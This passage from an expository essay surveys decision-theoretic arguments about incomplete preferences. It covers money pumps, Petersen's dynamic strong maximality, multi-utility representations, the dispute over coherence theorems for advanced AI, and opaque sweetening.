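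Gustafsson can accept all of this. He agrees that taking law at the fourth offer isn't irrational, and says that the Conservative Approach by itself is consistent with separability. A conflict with separability arises only if breaking the tie the other way is irrational. So a reply to the money-pump argument can use the policy in two ways.

If rationality requires the policy, then taking music minus $1 at the fourth offer is irrational, and separability is false. Gustafsson's derivation of the precaution principle then fails, because it uses separability to place the mistake at the earlier choice. But the defender has to explain what is wrong with taking music minus $1 when the only alternative is law. It isn't enough to say that the policy saves money. By the fourth offer there is no money left to save, because music at full pay is gone, and the chooser does not regard law as better than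 music minus $1.

If rationality permits the policy but doesn't require it, either choice is acceptable at the fourth offer, and there is nothing to explain. But then separability still holds, so the defender has to reject a different step in Gustafsson's derivation. The natural candidate is the claim that someone who refuses music and then takes music minus $1 must have chosen irrationally at some point. The confident chooser with a tie-breaking rule already seemed to be a counterexample. On this version, a rational agent with gaps can, but need not, lose a dollar by failing to do what they reasonably expected to do.

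The second version seems better, because a single surprising loss is easier to accept than a requirement with no reason behind it. It also fits what Rabinowicz has said about resolute choice. According to Gustafsson, Rabinowicz stressed in 1995 that it is rational to *expect* oneself to follow the Conservative Approach, and it is unclear whether he thought that violating it would be irrational. When he discusses cyclic preferences in *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz accepts that a resolute chooser can't be exploited but denies that rationality requires anyone to be resolute. He suggests that the rationality of actions should be judged at each choice rather than globally. He also doubts that being exploitable is enough to show that someone's preferences are irrational.

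Gustafsson also objects that the wish to avoid money pumps cannot be the sole motive for the policy. Complete preferences would avoid them too, so Gustafsson thinks the defence assumes the point at issue. This would be a good objection if Thornley were trying to prove that rational agents ought to have gaps. But the money-pump argument is supposed to show that gaps are irrational because they lead to a loss. If an agent can keep its gaps and avoid the loss, the argument has a serious problem, even if the agent could also have avoided the loss another way.

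Thornley's claim is about advanced artificial agents, so it depends only on whether such agents might follow the policy, not on whether following it is rational. Gustafsson replied that he could not see why consequentialism, by which he means choosing only on the basis of outcomes that can still be reached, should be less plausible for artificial agents than for others. That is a fair reply about rationality, but it gives little reason to predict that an agent built or trained to avoid losses would ignore its own history, since ignoring it exposes an agent with gaps to the loss.

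### Intransitive choices without a loss

The economist Michael Mandler reached a related conclusion in 2005. He separated an agent's psychological preferences, meaning its own judgements of which outcomes are better, from its choices. He found that if the psychological preferences are transitive but incomplete, the choices can be intransitive without leading the agent to an outcome it judges worse than one it could have had. This requires the agent's choices to depend on what it already holds or has already done.

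A simple example is a chooser who keeps their current job unless offered one they strictly prefer. If they have the music career, they refuse L+, the legal career with an extra dollar. If they have the ordinary legal career L, they refuse music but accept L+. The only swap they ever make is from L to L+, which is an improvement, even though treating each choice as a preference would produce a cycle like that of the dean's candidate (music over L+, L over music, and L+ over L).

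An observer who saw only the choices might therefore wrongly conclude that this chooser has a cyclic preference. The example also shows that the demand for transitivity has different force for preferences than for choices. A cycle in strict preference exposes the dean's candidate to a forced loss, but the same cycle in choices causes no loss when it comes from gaps and a habit of staying put.

In other cases, though, staying put means missing a gain. Suppose the law firm will offer L+ only to someone who has first joined the orchestra. A chooser who starts with L and refuses every swap that isn't an immediate improvement will turn down the orchestra and never get L+. They miss a free dollar, though they haven't paid for something they could have kept. A rule that fully protects an agent must therefore take into account the options a swap would open up as well as the options the agent had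 earlier.

### Strong maximality

To choose between plans, an agent with incomplete preferences needs a rule for which options it may choose from a set. Bradley argues that the usual rule, maximality, is slightly too permissive. In his example, a teacher ranks three students but knows only a range for each score.

| Student | Maths | English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
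| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats overlapping ranges as level. Ann is clearly better than Bob at maths and level with him in English, so the teacher ranks her higher. Bob and Carol are each better in one subject, and the teacher ranks them equally. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, and the teacher leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require the teacher to rank Ann above Carol, since Ann is above Bob and Bob is equal to Carol. Bradley thinks the teacher may rank Ann above Carol but doesn't have to.

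Suppose the teacher will give one of the three a prize. Maximality excludes Bob, because Ann is better, but allows Carol, because nobody is strictly better than Carol. It seems odd to allow Carol and exclude Bob when the teacher regards them as equals. Bradley's rule of strong maximality avoids this. The teacher first eliminates everyone to whom she strictly prefers someone else, then everyone she ranks equally with a student already eliminated, and repeats the second step until nobody else drops out. She eliminates Bob first and then Carol, whom she ranks equally with Bob, so only Ann may get the prize.

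The example is open to question. If overlapping ranges make two students level in a subject, Ann and Carol are level in both, so one might expect the teacher to rank them equally rather than leave them unranked. But then her ranking would be complete and would contain a cycle of weak preferences, one of them strict, from Ann to Bob to Carol and back to Ann.

Suzumura consistency, the condition that van Hees and colleagues used in their analysis of small amendments, excludes exactly such cycles. Bradley holds that it, rather than full transitivity, is the right consistency condition for incomplete preferences. He proves that, for finite sets, strong maximality always leaves the agent something to choose if and only if the agent's preferences are Suzumura-consistent. He also proves that strong and ordinary maximality permit the same options when preferences are transitive.

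Because the career chooser's preferences are transitive, the stronger rule gives the same results as maximality. If the chooser applies it separately to each of the two swaps, it permits both. The chooser can rule out the two swaps only by applying the rule to plans and keeping track of time.

### Petersen's theorems

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) does this with a rule called dynamic strong maximality. At each point, the agent considers the plans still available and acceptable under strong maximality. It may pick any of these plans that none of the others strictly dominated earlier. This second condition is a partial tie-breaker, so the rule never requires the agent to choose against its preferences. Petersen was responding to the worry that if AI systems are designed with preferential gaps so that people can shut them down, the gaps would lead them into dominated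 plans.

In the four-offer pump, the results available at the start are law, law minus $1, law minus $2, music and music minus $1. Only law and music meet the first condition, so the chooser does not pay at the first offer, even if they are certain they would later take music. This closes the loophole in Thornley's policy. If the chooser reaches the fourth offer, law and music minus $1 both meet the first condition, but the chooser keeps law because the plan of taking music was once available and dominated the plan of taking music minus $1.

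The rule also handles the failed audition, because a plan covers what to do however things turn out. "Audition, and take the clerk's job if it goes badly" may be an acceptable plan even though the clerk's job is worse than the legal career the chooser gave up. If the audition fails, the chooser can take the clerk's job as planned.

Petersen distinguishes two kinds of safety. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even when its preferences permit either. Opportunism is stronger, and the chooser who stayed in L and missed the free dollar is not opportunistic.

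Whether an agent is safe may depend on how it plans, so Petersen treats several kinds of planner separately. A myopic agent treats each choice as if it were the last. A naive agent picks an acceptable plan from all those still open and takes its first step, without asking whether it will later change course. A sophisticated agent uses backward induction, and when it meets a tie, it compares the consequences of breaking it each way. A resolute agent picks a plan at the start and carries it out, even if this means choosing against its preferences later. The results below assume that preferences are Suzumura-consistent.

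| Planner | Rule | Conditions | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| myopic | strong maximality | certainty | unexploitable |
| naive | dynamic strong maximality | certainty, or a restricted kind of uncertainty | opportunistic |
| sophisticated | strong maximality | none that would guarantee it | not always opportunistic |
| sophisticated | dynamic strong maximality | certainty or uncertainty | opportunistic |
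| resolute | keep to the initial plan | certainty or uncertainty | opportunistic by construction |

Petersen shows that, under certainty, any course of action a naive agent finds acceptable now will remain acceptable as the agent follows it, and any course it finds acceptable later was also acceptable earlier. The agent can therefore reach all the outcomes that were strongly maximal at the start, and no others. As Petersen says, this is not very surprising, since the tie-breaker is designed to produce it.

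The result under uncertainty holds as long as the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. Ordinary gambles meet this condition. For example, the orchestra's judgement of an audition doesn't depend on whether the candidate would accept the clerk's job after failing. A sequential version of Newcomb's problem violates the condition, because the situation the agent faces can depend on a prediction of what it will do later. The theorem for sophisticated agents covers even these cases.

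The negative result shows that foresight alone isn't enough. Petersen attributes it to backward induction comparing options locally, whereas under strong maximality the choice between two options can depend on whether a third is present. In Bradley's student example, suppose the teacher can give the prize to Carol now, or wait and choose between Ann and Bob. Reasoning backwards, she predicts that she would choose Ann over Bob, so her choice now is effectively between Carol and Ann. She hasn't ranked those two against each other, so she may pick Carol. If she had considered all three students together, strong maximality would have excluded both Carol and Bob. It is debatable whether picking Carol is a loss, since the teacher doesn't strictly prefer Ann to Carol, but the rule doesn't allow Carol to be chosen from the full set.

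Petersen gives no formal derivation for resolute agents. By definition, such an agent never carries out a plan that was worse, according to its original preferences, than another it could have chosen. This kind of safety is the easiest to guarantee but the hardest to defend as rational, because a resolute agent may have to override its current preferences, which naive and sophisticated agents who follow dynamic strong maximality never do.

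These results depend on the agent knowing the structure of its decision tree, or at least having probabilities for how it might unfold, so they don't cover offers the agent never imagined. An agent that keeps excluding options because of its past choices might also come to behave as if its preferences were complete, but that would not make it easier to exploit.

### A forcing pump that does not force

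Petersen says an agent with gaps, even a myopic one, cannot be forced into a sure loss, but Gustafsson says the four-offer pump forces such an agent to pay. Both can be right about what follows from their assumptions, because they mean different things by "forcing".

For Petersen, a pump is forcing if the agent's own preferences compel it to accept the loss. For Gustafsson, it is forcing if rationality requires each step, and rationality can require more than following one's preferences. In the four-offer pump, the precaution principle, rather than the chooser's preferences, requires accepting the loss.

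A myopic chooser shows how weak Petersen's first result is. They hold law, so they refuse law minus $1 and law minus $2, which are law with less pay. They may also refuse music, because they don't rank it against law. At the last offer, they may then swap law for music minus $1, even though they just turned down music at full pay. This loss doesn't contradict the theorem, because nothing forced them into it. To be sure of avoiding it, they need dynamic strong maximality or Thornley's policy.

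The disagreement is therefore about which rule governs a choice between two options in a gap. Gustafsson lets the chooser take either one, whatever happened earlier, and requires them to guard against both possibilities in advance. Petersen and Thornley let the chooser's history determine which one to take, which leaves nothing to guard against. No theorem can decide between these rules. Petersen proves that an agent who follows dynamic strong maximality won't end up with a dominated plan, but not that following it is rational.

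Gustafsson's argument against gaps also depends on the principle that preferences are irrational if they would force an otherwise rational agent to choose irrationally. A chooser who follows dynamic strong maximality refuses the first two offers, and may refuse the third and keep law at the fourth. Gustafsson accepts that keeping law at the fourth offer isn't irrational. To fault this chooser, he has to say that refusing music at the third offer was irrational, even though the chooser correctly expected to keep law and strictly prefers no other job in the tree to law.

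## Whether the threat of domination forces a cardinal scale

If a chooser with gaps in their preferences can refuse the broker's offers without being irrational, Gustafsson loses his argument for completeness and also his arguments for other axioms that assume it. *Money-Pump Arguments* lists completeness among the assumptions behind his arguments for transitivity, continuity, and the version of independence that the expected utility theorem needs. Some weaker requirements do not depend on completeness.

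| Requirement | What it demands | Does the argument assume completeness? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| acyclicity | no cycle of strict preferences | no |
| strong acyclicity | no cycle of weak preferences that contains a strict one | no |
| transitivity | if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z | yes |
| weak independence | if X ≻ Y, mixing the same chance of Z into both does not reverse the preference | no |
| strong independence | if X ≻ Y, mixing the same chance of Z into both preserves the preference | yes, and transitivity |
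| continuity | no infinitely large differences in preference | yes, and transitivity and strong independence |

A money pump exploits an agent's strict preferences, so an agent who violates an axiom by lacking a preference may have nothing to exploit. Suppose a chooser prefers law to teaching and teaching to the clerk's job. If they also prefer the clerk's job to law, they have a cycle like that of the dean's candidate. If they are indifferent between law and the clerk's job, Gustafsson takes a dollar off the legal salary. They still prefer law minus $1 to teaching, but they now prefer the clerk's job to law minus $1, which again creates a cycle. But if there is a gap between law and the clerk's job, the gap can remain after the dollar is removed, and then there is no cycle. Gustafsson excludes this case by appealing to completeness, as he does in a separate argument that covers only the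 transitivity of strict preference.

This is also awkward for some defenders of gaps. Thornley's proof that his policy never goes against a preference assumes that strict preferences are transitive, and anyone who rejects completeness needs some other reason to believe that. Petersen's theorems are less vulnerable because they require only Suzumura consistency, which is another name for strong acyclicity, and Gustafsson can defend strong acyclicity without completeness.

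The money pump for independence follows the same pattern. The person in the earlier example prefers a sure $1 million to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but has the opposite preference once a one-in-three chance of nothing is mixed into both. Suppose they hold a ticket that gives them a coin toss for $3 million if a die lands on one to four, and nothing if it lands on five or six. The ticket therefore gives them a one-in-three chance of $3 million. A broker offers to leave in exchange for a dollar. If the person refuses and then rolls a four or less, the broker will offer to swap the coin toss for a sure $1 million.

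The person would accept that swap, so if they refuse to pay now, they will end up with a two-in-three chance of $1 million. They like this less than their present ticket minus a dollar, so they pay. They could have kept the ticket for free by refusing both offers.

The argument relies on two strict preferences and does not assume completeness, so it also applies to people who have gaps elsewhere in their preferences. But someone who has a gap between the two mixed lotteries, instead of a preference, may refuse to pay, and the pump then no longer forces a loss. Strong independence rules out this gap, but Gustafsson's only reason for ruling it out is completeness. He notes that weak independence cannot replace strong independence in the expected utility theorem.

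Gustafsson's case for continuity is weaker still, and he calls it almost a money-pump argument. Suppose the person who would accept no risk of death, however tiny, for a second candy bar holds a ticket that gives two candy bars with a minute risk of death. They will pay some fixed sum to remove the risk, and the sum does not shrink as the risk does. A broker can therefore collect the money in return for almost nothing. But because the broker does give something, the person is not quite paying for what they could have kept for free. Gustafsson therefore has to add that it is irrational to pay a fixed amount for what one was arbitrarily likely to get anyway. He concedes that this may be less plausible than his usual premise, and many sensible people would agree to pay a cent to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of death.

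Someone who believes that gaps are rational can still accept the other three axioms for reasons unrelated to brokers. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, treat independence as a plausible standard for preferences under uncertainty. They don't think it holds for every kind of mixture, since few people's preferences over blends of coffee, milk and sugar would satisfy it. Much of utility theory remains if we drop only completeness.

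### One function or a set of functions

Aumann's 1962 utility theory uses a single function, but the implication runs only from preferences to utilities. If the agent strictly prefers X to Y, then X has the higher average utility, and if the agent is indifferent, the averages are equal. But X can have the higher average without the agent preferring it. Suppose we give law a utility of 5, law with an extra dollar 5.001, and music 6. These numbers fit the career chooser's only strict preference, which is for the extra dollar, and they would fit it equally well if music had a utility of 4. Neither assignment shows that the chooser's preferences have a gap, and a reader who inferred preferences from the numbers would wrongly conclude that the chooser prefers music or disprefers it.

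Aumann published a correction in 1964 because one of the theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, or if the assumption that excludes infinitely large differences is strengthened. Fishburn (1975), in *Bounded One-Way Expected Utility*, showed that a one-way function doesn't require transitive preferences, as long as they are acyclic.

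Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, represent the gaps as well, by using a set of functions. The idea is an old one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had mentioned in 1944 that without completeness one would get a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they found it less satisfactory and left it undeveloped, and Aumann could not see how to work it out. In a multi-utility representation there is a set U of utility functions such that, for all lotteries X and Y,

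X ≿ Y exactly when Σ P_X(o) · u(o) ≥ Σ P_Y(o) · u(o) for every u in U.

The agent strictly prefers X to Y when every function ranks X at least as high and at least one ranks it higher. If two functions disagree about which is higher, there is a gap. The theorem is that such a set exists if and only if the agent's preferences are transitive and satisfy independence and a slightly strengthened form of continuity. (Every option must also be at least as good as itself, and the possible outcomes must form what mathematicians call a compact metric space, as any finite list of outcomes does.)

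Two functions are enough to describe the career chooser.

| Outcome | u₁ | u₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a seat on the highest court | 1 | 1 |
| law with an extra dollar | 0.8001 | 0.7001 |
| law | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| music | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| unemployment | 0 | 0 |

Law with an extra dollar scores higher than law on both functions, so the chooser prefers it. Law scores higher than music on u₁ but lower on u₂, so there is a gap between them, and the extra dollar doesn't close it. A raise large enough to lift law above 0.9 on u₂ would close the gap.

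The same functions reproduce the range of odds over which this chooser couldn't rank music against a gamble on the court seat. A lottery that gives the seat with probability p, and unemployment otherwise, averages p on both functions. The chooser prefers the lottery if p is 0.9 or more, prefers music if p is 0.6 or less, and can't rank the two if p is in between.

Both functions are cardinal scales, so utility can be cardinal without completeness. Independence and continuity make it cardinal, and completeness guarantees only that one scale is enough. Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, makes the related point that two things can be comparable in value even if no common unit measures both. The career chooser has no single unit for law and music, but still ranks the court seat above either.

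More than one set of functions can represent the same preferences. We could add the average of u₁ and u₂, on which law and music both score 0.75. The set would still represent the same preferences, because whenever u₁ and u₂ agree about a pair, their average agrees too. The tie at 0.75 therefore doesn't show that the chooser is indifferent between law and music. Dubra and colleagues prove that two sets of functions represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same family by adding functions, rescaling them, shifting their zero points and taking limits. The theorem also doesn't settle what the functions stand for. Someone who thinks that "prefers" is vague could treat each function as one way of making the word precise.

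The preferences are transitive because all the functions must agree. Suppose instead that the chooser weakly preferred X to Y whenever at least one function ranked X at least as high. They would then be indifferent between law and music, and between music and law with an extra dollar, but would still prefer law with the extra dollar to law alone. These preferences are complete but intransitive, like those of the traveller choosing between Austin and Boston. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* describes the same trade-off for people who have one utility function but consider several probability distributions. Requiring all the distributions to agree, as in Bewley's model, makes preferences transitive but possibly incomplete, while requiring only one makes them complete but possibly intransitive.

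No set of utility functions can represent the preferences of the person with the candy bars. McCarthy and colleagues show that every such representation requires a form of continuity, which this person violates. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) contains a similar impossibility result for a set of lexicographic preferences, in which one consideration only breaks ties in another. McCarthy and colleagues also prove that continuity is sufficient when the space of options has at most countably many dimensions, but that every larger space has some preferences that satisfy continuity and independence and still have no multi-utility representation. This problem cannot arise for lotteries over a few careers. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) gives a more complicated representation for agents who satisfy independence but may violate completeness, transitivity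 and continuity.

### From undominated plans to weights

Any sum of u₁ and u₂ with positive weights is a one-way utility in Aumann's sense. Weighting u₁ more heavily favours law, and weighting u₂ more heavily favours music, but every such sum respects all of the chooser's strict preferences. An agent who maximises one of these sums therefore never picks a dominated plan. For many choices, the much stronger converse is also true, so an agent who avoids dominated plans has to behave as if it had a single scale.

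Suppose a town council wants more trees and more working street lamps, but has no view about how many trees a lamp is worth. It has $1,000 to spend in each of two districts. The money buys 10 trees or 2 lamps in the north, and 4 trees or 4 lamps in the south.

| Plan | Trees | Lamps | Best if a lamp is worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| trees in both districts | 14 | 0 | at most 1 tree |
| trees in the north, lamps in the south | 10 | 4 | between 1 and 5 trees |
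| lamps in both districts | 0 | 6 | at least 5 trees |
| lamps in the north, trees in the south | 4 | 2 | never best |

A council that follows the plan in the bottom row gives up 10 trees for 2 lamps in the north, as if a lamp were worth at least 5 trees. In the south it gives up 4 lamps for 4 trees, as if a lamp were worth at most one tree. Because these rates are inconsistent, it gets fewer trees and fewer lamps than it would by swapping the two districts' budgets, so we can tell the plan is wasteful without an exchange rate between trees and lamps.

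The general result applies to convex sets of options, meaning sets that contain every mixture of any two of their members. The council's options form such a set if it can divide each district's money as it likes. In a convex set, every undominated option maximises some weighted sum of the scores, in which no weight is negative and at least one is positive. With two goods, a graph with trees on one axis and lamps on the other shows why. The points with more of both goods than an undominated plan lie above and to the right of it, and the council can't reach any of them. A straight line through the plan separates these points from the ones the council can reach, and the slope of the line gives a rate of exchange between trees and lamps.

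The result becomes more demanding when the council plans several choices together. Suppose it plants trees in both districts this year and repairs lamps in both districts next year, at the same prices. Each year's plan is undominated on its own. Together they yield 14 trees and 6 lamps, whereas planting in the north and repairing in the south in both years would yield 20 trees and 8 lamps. If the council cares only about the totals, it can avoid such waste only by acting as if one rate applied throughout. This is the best argument that the threat of domination forces a scale on an agent, and it doesn't assume the agent's preferences were complete to begin with.

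Even so, the scale it yields is only loosely determined. A council that plants in the north and repairs in the south is consistent with any rate between one and five trees per lamp. Another council with the same preferences could choose one of the other two undominated plans, and a different rate would fit it. For each undominated plan, some rate makes it best, but it doesn't follow that the council used a rate to choose its plan. A council that values each additional lamp less than the last will also choose an undominated plan, and the rate that fits will then describe its trade-off only at that plan.

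We can test whether the rate expresses a preference by considering other offers the council might get. If the council valued a lamp at three trees, it would have to give up two trees for an extra lamp and refuse to give up four. A council with no view about the rate may accept both offers or refuse both. It only has to avoid refusing to give up two trees for a lamp while agreeing to give up four.

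### When the options are not convex

The result fails without convexity. Suppose an agent has three options, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two scales. Neither extreme option dominates (4, 4), since each is worse on one scale. If the first scale has weight w and the second 1 − w, the extreme options have weighted sums of 10w and 10(1 − w), at least one of which is 5 or more. The option (4, 4) has a sum of 4 whatever the weights, so no weighting makes it best. Under maximality, an agent with preference gaps may still choose (4, 4), and so avoid dominated options without maximizing any weighted sum.

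The usual reply is that the agent can always toss a coin. A fair toss between the two extreme options has an average score of (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both scales. Allowing coins of every bias makes the set of options convex, so the weighted-sum result applies again.

But besides the avoidance of dominated plans, that reply assumes that the scores are already cardinal. If we knew only the order of the options on each scale, we could just as well write the middle option's scores as (6, 6), and then the coin toss would be worse on both scales. So the result combines several cardinal scales into one, but it can't produce a cardinal scale from rankings alone.

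The reply also assumes that the agent ranks gambles by their average scores. Independence and continuity would justify this, but Gustafsson's arguments for the strong forms of those axioms depend on completeness. The agent doesn't prefer either possible result of the toss, (10, 0) or (0, 10), to (4, 4), and philosophers disagree about whether such an agent must prefer the toss itself to (4, 4).

Duarte (2026), in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation*, makes a more radical objection. He constructs a multi-utility theory for acts with quantum outcomes and abandons sure loss as a criterion of rationality, because he thinks it already assumes some commensurability. This is a fair objection to arguments that count every loss in money, since the agent may not accept money as a common measure. It has less force against the idea of a dominated plan, because the council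 needs no common measure to see that 10 trees and 4 lamps are better than 4 trees and 2 lamps.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

Writers on AI safety have often claimed that there are "coherence theorems" implying that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. They add that sufficiently advanced AI systems won't pursue dominated strategies, and conclude that such systems will maximise expected utility. In his essay, Thornley replies that no such coherence theorems exist, and he examines the theorems that people have cited.

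Like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the later theorems of Leonard Savage and of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey don't involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability can be led into bets that are certain to lose, but they place no constraint on what the person prefers. Cox's theorem is also about degrees of belief, and it doesn't involve losses.

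The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that the threat of domination forces a cardinal scale. It concerns policies, which specify what an agent will do after each observation it might make. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. If there are finitely many states, observations and actions, and the agent may randomise, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every state a positive probability.

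This is the weighted-sum result with states in place of goods and probabilities in place of weights. The scores (10, 0) and (0, 10) could be the payoffs of bets on two rival candidates in an election, and (4, 4) the payoff of a hedge. Whatever probabilities the agent assigns to the candidates, one of the bets has a higher expected payoff than the hedge. Tossing a coin to choose between the bets has an expected payoff of 5 whichever candidate wins.

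Thornley objects that the theorem assumes numerical payoffs. Scoring how well a policy does in each state with a single number requires a utility function over outcomes, and so complete and transitive preferences over them. Given such preferences, the theorem shows that an undominated agent acts as if it had probabilities, but it can't show that an agent must have complete preferences, because it assumes them.

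In the comments on the essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the risks of AI, offered to supply the missing assumptions. He argued that preferences must be transitive, because an agent with cyclic preferences will pay a penny for each trade around the cycle. He added that they must be complete, because if the agent has no ranking between two goods, a trader can swap them in whichever direction helps complete a money pump. With both assumptions, the complete class theorem applies, so there is at least one coherence theorem after all.

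Thornley answered that the first pump supports only acyclicity, which is weaker than transitivity, and that an agent can avoid the second by following Thornley's policy on options it has turned down. Both answers are correct. The first also agrees with Gustafsson's lists, in which completeness is needed to argue for transitivity but not for acyclicity. Also, a theorem combined with a money-pump argument is not itself a theorem.

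Yudkowsky replied that what matters is whether an agent is dominated, not whether some function can represent it. He said that a rock is never dominated, but only because it has no preferences, and he asked for a concrete example of an agent that steers the future, lacks coherent preferences and still isn't dominated. Thornley pointed out that one can describe a rock as indifferent between everything, which would make its preferences complete. He then described an agent that prefers A to a soured version of A and has preferential gaps between B and both of them, though Yudkowsky had wanted to hear what such an agent would do.

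The town council is one answer to Yudkowsky. It plants trees or repairs lamps without ever getting less of both than it could have, and it has no rate of exchange between them. But the example also partly supports him, because an observer could describe any of the council's undominated plans as chosen by a council that did have a rate.

Thornley's explanation of why the complete class theorem doesn't apply is compatible with this. He argued that the proof needs completeness because, without it, no real-valued utility function can score a policy. No single function can, but an agent who satisfies the other axioms has a set of functions, and we can score each policy separately for every state and every function. With two states and the career chooser's two functions, each policy has four scores. If the agent can randomise, and ranks gambles by their averages, the policies form a convex set,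 and every undominated policy maximises some weighted sum of its four scores.

The weights in that sum could favour u₁ in one state and u₂ in the other, so that the agent acts as if its tastes depended on the state of the world, which doesn't fit the standard theory. *The shape of incomplete preferences* describes a similar complication. If one drops two of the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty, completeness and the axiom that tastes don't depend on the state, the result is a set of probabilities paired with utilities that vary from state to state. To recover ordinary utilities, one needs a stronger version of the second axiom.

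For some agents with preferential gaps, a theorem derives weights from undominated policies, but its premises include transitivity, independence and continuity. Thornley is right that the threat of domination alone doesn't yield expected utility maximisation.

Another commenter proposed a weaker kind of coherence. An agent with transitive but incomplete preferences might behave as if it rolled a die to pick a utility function before each game, then played the whole game by that function. The weighted-sum result confirms this for convex sets of options, at least if the function may be a weighted average of those in the agent's set. It is false for other sets, because an agent that can't randomise may choose (4, 4) from the three options, and this choice maximises none of the utility functions that the die could select.

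Another objection in the thread was that the agent Thornley describes differs only minutely from one that maximises expected utility. Thornley agreed about an agent with a single gap, but replied that an agent can have any number of gaps without pursuing dominated strategies, and may then behave quite differently from a maximiser. The size of the difference depends on how much the agent plans at once. If the council makes one plan for all its future spending, a single rate will fit all its choices. If it treats each year's budget as a separate problem, it may spend everything on trees one year and everything on lamps the next, losing the 6 trees and 2 lamps that a joint plan would have saved.

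## Choosing between gambles when outcomes cannot be ranked

The argument that some single scale fits every undominated choice relied on coin tosses and assumed that the agent ranks such gambles by their average scores. Someone with gaps in their preferences needs a way to rank gambles, because few careers turn out exactly as planned. But averages are harder to defend when the agent can't rank the outcomes themselves. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) describes preferences for which two natural ways of judging a gamble give conflicting results.

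Suppose that a fair coin has already decided which contracts are in two sealed envelopes, and the chooser may open only one envelope.

| | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| plain envelope | law | music |
| sweetened envelope | music plus $1 | law plus $1 |

As before, the chooser prefers neither law nor music to the other, and adding a dollar to either one does not change this. A coin toss decides which career contract goes in which envelope, and one envelope is sweetened with an extra dollar. Both envelopes give an even chance of each career, so it seems foolish to refuse the sweetened one. But if the coin landed heads, the choice is between law and music plus $1, and if it landed tails, the choice is between music and law plus $1. The chooser prefers neither option in either case, so they know that they would not prefer the sweetened envelope if they could see both contracts.

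Philosophers call this problem opaque sweetening. Hare says decision theorists must choose between two answers to it, and he gives a way to extend the standard theory to fit each.

### The case for taking the dollar

Stochastic dominance is one principle that favours the sweetened envelope. It requires an agent to prefer a gamble that dominates another. On the usual definition, one gamble dominates another if, for every outcome, it is at least as likely to give something the agent likes at least as much as that outcome, and for some outcome it is more likely to do so. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, give the example of a bet that pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, and another that pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. The first bet dominates because it gives even chances of $4 and $2, while the second gives even chances of $3 and $1. Nobody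 would refuse the first just because it pays less on tails. Ralf Bader argues in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) that we should use the principle even when some outcomes are not comparable.

The usual definition of dominance needs to be changed when preferences have gaps. Suppose the town council can choose between two gambles. The first gives two trees and two lamps with a probability slightly above two-thirds, and otherwise nothing. The second gives two trees, two lamps, or both pairs, with equal chances. By the usual definition the first gamble dominates, even though it may give nothing and the second can't. Lederman follows Jeffrey Russell in using a stricter test, which requires that we can divide both gambles into matching slices of probability so that every slice of the first is at least as good as its partner and at least one is better. The sweetened envelope still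 passes this test, because we can match law plus $1 with law, and music plus $1 with music.

Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* explains another of Hare's arguments with a third gamble, an envelope that holds law plus $1 on heads and music plus $1 on tails. This envelope beats the plain one whichever way the coin landed. It differs from the sweetened envelope only in which side of the coin goes with which career, and that shouldn't matter to the chooser. So the sweetened envelope must also beat the plain one.

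Representing the preferences with a set of utility functions leads to the same choice. The extra dollar raises the average utility under every function in the set, and the average doesn't depend on which side of the coin goes with which career. Anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms of the multi-utility theorem therefore prefers the sweetened envelope, even though the functions rank law and music differently.

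### The case for a free choice

Bales, Cohen and Handfield hold in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that the chooser may take either envelope. Their principle, Competitiveness, permits an act if, however the world turns out, its outcome is not worse than any alternative's. Taking the plain envelope satisfies Competitiveness because neither contract in it is worse than the other envelope's contract. Francis and Gustafsson call a closely related principle statewise maximality.

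Part of the support for Competitiveness comes from a case that doesn't involve opaque sweetening. One option gives law plus $1 on both heads and tails, and another gives law on heads and music on tails. Bales and colleagues think the first is clearly required, because it is better on heads and no worse on tails. They explain this with a stronger principle, that one must choose a competitive act if some acts are competitive and others are not. But the judgement is open to doubt, because a chooser with the two utility functions used earlier for the career chooser would have a gap between these options. On the second function, music is good enough that the law-or-music option has the higher average, 0.8 against 0.7001.

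Hare formulated another argument for free choice, based on the idea that we may defer to a better-informed version of ourselves. A review of his 2013 book *The Limits of Kindness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains this view with a rescue. Suppose you would have no preference between saving one particular person in three hours and a different person in two and a half. On the deferential view, you may still have no preference between the longer and shorter routes when you don't know who is where. Hare replied that in that situation you have some reason to take the shorter route and none to take the longer one.

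Miriam Schoenfield argued in 2014 that the chooser can be certain the sweetened envelope won't lead to an improvement in value. We care about achieving value, so in her view a theory that requires us to take that envelope makes a fetish of *expected* value. Bader answered that stochastic dominance alone requires taking it, and one can accept that principle without caring about expected value.

### Why full information does not settle it

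Francis and Gustafsson examine the inference from what a chooser would prefer with full information to what the chooser may prefer now. Suppose a coin is tossed, and one envelope holds law plus $1 on heads and law on tails, while the other holds law on heads and law plus $1 on tails. A chooser who knew how the coin landed would not be indifferent between the envelopes, since one would hold an extra dollar, but a chooser who doesn't know should be. So we can't always adopt the attitudes we know we would have with full information.

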